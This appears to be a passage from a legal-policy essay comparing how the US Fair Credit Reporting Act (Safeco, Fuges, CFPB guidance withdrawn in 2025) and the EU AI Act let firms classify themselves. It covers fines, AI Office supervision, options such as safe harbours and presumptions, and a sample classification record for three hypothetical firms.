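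The US Supreme Court decided what "wilful" means in the Fair Credit Reporting Act in *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007). The Act requires a notice when a credit report leads to an "increase" in the charge for insurance. Safeco used credit reports to set prices for new customers, and did not notify those it charged more because of their reports. It argued that a customer's first price can't be an increase, because there is no earlier price to compare it with.

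The Court rejected that reading and held that a first price can require a notice and that wilful violations include reckless ones, according to FindLaw's summary of the opinion. But Safeco did not have to pay, because its reading was wrong but not objectively unreasonable. According to the Federal Bar Association (2007), a company is reckless only if its reading carries a much higher risk of breaking the law than a merely careless reading would. Safeco's reading had some basis in the text, the trial court had agreed with it, and no appeals court or FTC guidance had warned against it.

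Safeco knew that the Act applied to it and disputed only one duty. In *Marie Ann Fuges v. Southwest Financial Services*, Southwest used the same defence to dispute whether it was a consumer reporting agency at all. Southwest sold lenders reports on who owned a property and what debts were secured on it. Fuges asked her bank for a larger home-equity credit line in 2008 and later sued Southwest.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2011) ended the case before trial. It found the Act ambiguous about Southwest's type of business and noted an "extraordinary dearth" of guidance from courts and agencies. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the decision in 2012. Southwest had never considered whether it was a consumer reporting agency, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Critical FCRA Development*. The law firm describes the result as a "safe harbor" for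 any company whose conduct fits an objectively reasonable reading of the Act, even if that reading is mistaken.

A firm that plausibly argues it falls outside the definition can therefore lose and still owe only the losses that people can prove. A court may also never decide whether the definition covers the firm. The trial court in *Fuges* did not decide whether the Act covered Southwest, so the next seller of property reports faced the same uncertainty and could raise the same defence.

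There is a good case for some protection of this kind. In *Zabriskie*, four federal judges split evenly on whether Fannie Mae was a consumer reporting agency, and it would be harsh to call a company reckless for giving the same answer as two of them. But under *Fuges*, a firm that never considered the question gets as much protection as one that paid for careful advice. The harm falls on the person with the false report, who had no say in how the firm read the law.

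The protection lasts only while the firm's reading remains reasonable. A clear appeals court decision can end it, and even nonbinding guidance from a regulator can weaken it. Firms therefore have a strong interest in what the regulator publishes and withdraws.

### Seven months of changing guidance

In its circular *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions*, published on 24 October 2024, the CFPB concluded that employers cannot use outside companies' reports about workers without following the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It included scores for a current worker's productivity or risk among these reports, and described vendors that record keystrokes, time spent on each task and the number of messages a worker sends.

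One of the CFPB's examples was a phone app that scores drivers and sends the scores to their employer. The app's developer could be assembling or evaluating information if it also used data from public sources or from its other customers. The CFPB applied the same reasoning to licensed software. In a footnote, it set aside the FTC staff's 1997 view of software sellers because the technology had changed. Vendors now often maintain their software continuously and license it as a service instead of selling it once. The agency also distinguished *Zabriskie*, which it thought depended on Fannie Mae's particular role in the mortgage market.

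Ogletree Deakins' *CFPB Issues Guidance With Aggressive Interpretation of FCRA Applicability to Employee Monitoring* reflects employers' concerns in its title, but the law firm accepted that applying the FCRA to background dossiers was not new.

The CFPB followed this with a proposed rule on data brokers, published on 13 December 2024. It would have specified when brokers count as consumer reporting agencies and when their data counts as a consumer report. Unlike the circular, a final rule would have had legal force.

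Neither document lasted. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Federal Register notice gave general reasons, such as reducing compliance burdens, but did not explain what, if anything, was wrong with the circular's reading of the Act.

Three days later the CFPB withdrew the data-broker proposal and gave more specific reasons. In *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025), the agency said that a rule was not "necessary or appropriate at this time" and that the proposal did not match its new policy objectives or its current interpretation of the Act, which it was revising. It also cited comments questioning whether the proposal fitted the Act's text and whether the agency had authority to issue it.

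Consumer advocates saw the proposal as a way to restore the Act's original reach. Lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center had argued in 2023 that courts had read the definitions more narrowly than they were written. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, condemned the withdrawal because it believed the rule would have clarified that many data brokers were already consumer reporting agencies.

Dan Smith, president of the trade association CDIA (2025), welcomed the withdrawal of the CFPB's proposal, which he said did not match the Act's plain text or the agency's powers. American Banker's *CFPB kills proposal to rein in data brokers* reports that brokers objected because they did not think the Act covered them. Many companies that use the identifying details at the top of a credit report to verify customers and prevent fraud also feared losing access to that information.

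The circular's treatment of scores stayed close to the text, because the definition has included "evaluating" information about people since 1970 and a vendor that scores workers for their employers is doing that on any ordinary reading. The industry's objection is stronger for names and addresses, which FTC staff had generally kept outside the definition. Including them is a large change that should come from Congress, or at least from a rule that can survive a court challenge.

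The definition's wording did not change during those seven months. A vendor like B could have relied on the FTC staff's software example in September 2024, read in November that the example was out of date, and found that warning gone by the following May. If B had paid to comply over the winter, a competitor that waited would have avoided the expense.

The withdrawals also affect lawsuits about later conduct. Eightfold, for example, could argue that its reading was reasonable in December 2025, when Kistler applied to PayPal, because the CFPB had already withdrawn its contrary guidance. Kistler could reply that the withdrawal didn't change the Act and that the circular was never binding.

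### Self-classification in the EU

The EU AI Act also leaves the first decision to the firm. Paragraph 13 of the European Commission's draft high-risk guidelines makes the provider responsible for assessing its own system, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities.

Some systems have a purpose on the Act's high-risk list but are exempt, for example because they perform only a preparatory task. Under the European Commission's *Article 6* text, a provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasons before selling the system and must register the system in an EU database. A vendor whose software only removes duplicate CVs might have to do both.

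The Commission proposed dropping this registration as part of the 2026 amendments. The EU's data protection bodies objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council restored the duty but simplified the entry. A provider still has to name the exemption it relies on, but no longer has to list the countries where it sells the system or summarise its reasons, so an authority that wants those reasons has to ask for them.

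A more serious limit of registration is that it applies only to firms that accept that their product's purpose is on the list. B claims to sell a conversation aid, not a hiring tool. If that were true, B would need no exemption and would have nothing to register. The database will therefore contain the cautious vendor that removes duplicate CVs but not B, whose product ranks people. To find B, an authority will have to read B's marketing or rely on complaints from applicants or from competitors that paid for a conformity assessment.

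Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 80* page, an authority with good reason to doubt a claimed exemption evaluates the system and, if the system is high-risk, orders the provider to bring it into compliance by a set date. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or misclassified the system to get around the rules.

Under *Safeco*, American courts ask whether a firm's reading was objectively reasonable, so a cynical firm can escape statutory damages if its lawyers later find a respectable argument. Article 80 instead treats deliberate avoidance more severely than an honest mistake, and gives the honest firm time to correct it. That is fairer, but the authority must prove what the firm intended. The high-risk rules don't apply to tools like B's until December 2027, so no one yet knows how hard proving intent will be.

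### Fines and powers over model providers

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists the maximum fines. Each is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. Most companies face the higher of the two, but small and medium-sized firms that break the rules on AI systems face the lower. The table compares the maximum fines for a firm with a turnover of €2 million, such as B, and one with a turnover of €20 billion.

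| Breach | Maximum in the Act | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €140,000 | €1.4 billion |
| Duties for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | €60,000 | €600 million |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €20,000 | €200 million |
| Duties of a general-purpose model provider | €15 million or 3% | €15 million | €600 million |

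The last row shows a large jump in the maximum fine for small firms. The European Commission's *Article 101* text, which covers model providers, always sets the maximum at the higher figure. If B trained A's model heavily enough to become the provider of a new one, its maximum fine would rise from €60,000 to €15 million. B would be very unlikely to pay that much, because the Commission must keep fines proportionate. Still, a small fine-tuner near the one-third threshold has a strong reason to document its compute.

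For its hiring tool, B has the opposite incentive. A conformity assessment could cost more than €60,000, and B might decide that a fine is cheaper. The authority's power to take the tool off the market is then a much better deterrent than the fine.

The 2026 amendments also allowed fines for firms that break the rules on helping a new provider or making written agreements with suppliers. Before that, suppliers had less reason to follow these rules.

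Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for model providers through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and order the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. An evaluation can include access to source code. Article 101 sets the maximum fine for refusing information or access at 3% of turnover, the same as for other breaches, not the 1% that Christoph gives.

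Fines under Article 101 require an intentional or negligent breach. A provider with a defensible reading of an unclear rule could argue that its breach was neither. The Commission must also consider a provider's commitments under a code of practice, which gives signatories some protection but not immunity.

The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers widely. Christoph calls it significantly underresourced and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The amendments require "adequate resources" but leave the amount to the normal budget process. In November 2026, civil-society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

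### When the supervisor depends on who built the model

National authorities supervise most AI systems. But under Article 75, as amended by the European Union's 2026 regulation, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The office also supervises systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

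B's hiring tool uses A's model, so a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises A. If A bought B, the AI Office would take over supervision of the tool, even though the software had not changed. The same would probably happen if B retrained the model heavily enough to become its provider, because B would then have developed both the model and the tool. Employer C would stay under its national authority either way, unless it belonged to the same group as the provider.

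Exceptions apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, to AI in critical infrastructure, and to certain systems used by police, border authorities, banks and courts. In these areas, sector expertise matters more than knowledge of the model.

Having one supervisor for both parts makes sense when a fault could lie in either. The AI Office can inspect the company's premises and order it to explain its system and keep data. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. But two similar hiring tools can now have different supervisors, which might disagree about what counts as a preparatory task. A national authority that suspects a problem in a system supervised by the AI Office can only ask it to act, and may wait up to four months to hear whether it will.

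The AI Office must publish its decisions on these systems, with the company's name and any penalty. Over time, these decisions could give other firms better notice than guidelines do, because each one applies the rules to a real product.

### The price of more certainty

Worked examples are the cheapest way to help firms classify themselves. A company with a dozen employees can compare its product with the systems in the European Commission's draft guidelines without hiring a lawyer. The Commission warns that its examples are not exhaustive and may change. Examples can also go out of date, as the FTC staff's software example did, and a firm can use the wording of a safe example to describe a product that works differently. Examples should therefore describe what a product does, and the regulator should review them on a fixed date.

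In an advance ruling, a regulator answers one firm's question about one product. Capitol Federal Savings received something close to this in 1997, although the FTC staff's answer didn't bind the courts. In the EU, a provider can ask the AI Act service desk or a market surveillance authority, but the draft guidelines contain no guarantee that the answer will be binding. Binding answers would be more useful but would need far more staff. If 5,000 firms each asked one question and each answer took three working days, they would occupy about 70 people for a year. A ruling should lapse when the product changes, because otherwise a firm could describe a harmless prototype and then sell something else.

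A safe harbour protects a firm from penalties if it meets certain conditions. The EU's regulatory sandboxes, in which firms develop and test systems under supervision, work this way. A firm that follows its agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines, but remains liable for damage to others. Each member state must have a sandbox running by August 2027. Places will be limited, so sandboxes suit unusual products better than common ones such as CV tools.

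*Safeco* protects many more firms and requires much less of them. A legislature could keep its protection for reasonable mistakes but limit it to firms that wrote down their reasoning before the dispute began and corrected the mistake promptly once they learned of it. This limit would have excluded Southwest. The protection should cover only penalties and statutory damages, so that people could still recover their actual losses. Firms might worry that a written record would become evidence against them, so the law should guarantee them some credit for an honest one.

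Under a presumption, the authority assumes a fact unless the firm disproves it. For example, a law could presume that any product a supplier sells to employers is a hiring tool if it scores or ranks named people. B could not rebut this just by pointing to its terms of service, and the authority would not have to reconstruct B's intentions. However, some harmless firms, such as the maker of a rota planner that ranks staff by when they are free to work, would have to prove that their products are not hiring tools. A presumption is also unfair if the firm can't get the evidence it needs, as when a fine-tuner doesn't know how much compute the original developer used.

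For common products such as hiring tools, a presumption combined with a safe harbour for documented mistakes would probably work best. The burden would fall on the firm, which knows how its product works, and a firm that made an honest effort would not be ruined by getting a hard question wrong. Regulators could then reserve advance rulings for products unlike any of the examples.

### A one-page record for A, B and C

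A useful classification record first describes the firm's conduct, then states the legal conclusion that follows from it. Each firm should write its record before launch, date it, attach the evidence and name a reviewer. The records below use the EU's roles and include the main American question where it matters.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Employer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What we do | Train a 70-billion-parameter model and publish its weights | Fine-tune A's model to rank job applicants and sell the tool to employers | Use B's tool to help choose whom to interview |
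| Our role | Provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk | Provider of a high-risk system, but not of a new model | Deployer of a high-risk system |
| Main reason | 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP of training, below the 10^25 threshold | The tool ranks people for jobs, and our fine-tuning used 0.3% of A's compute | We use the tool for the purpose B assessed and have not altered it |
| Evidence | Training logs, licence and release date | Compute estimate, advertisements, customer list and product design | Contract, B's instructions and a list of our settings |
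| Main doubt | Whether our licence qualifies for the open-source exception | Whether hosting the tool makes us a consumer reporting agency in the US | Whether we must send American applicants adverse-action notices |
| What would change the answer | Training past 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | Much heavier training, or adding outside data about applicants | Using the tool for promotions, adding video analysis or selling it under our name |

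B's record contradicts its marketing of the tool as a conversation aid. B has to correct the marketing, because changing the record to match would mean leaving out what the tool does. C should ask for a copy before buying. If B's version describes a conversation aid while C's describes a tool for choosing interviewees, C has found the problem before any applicant loses a job over it.
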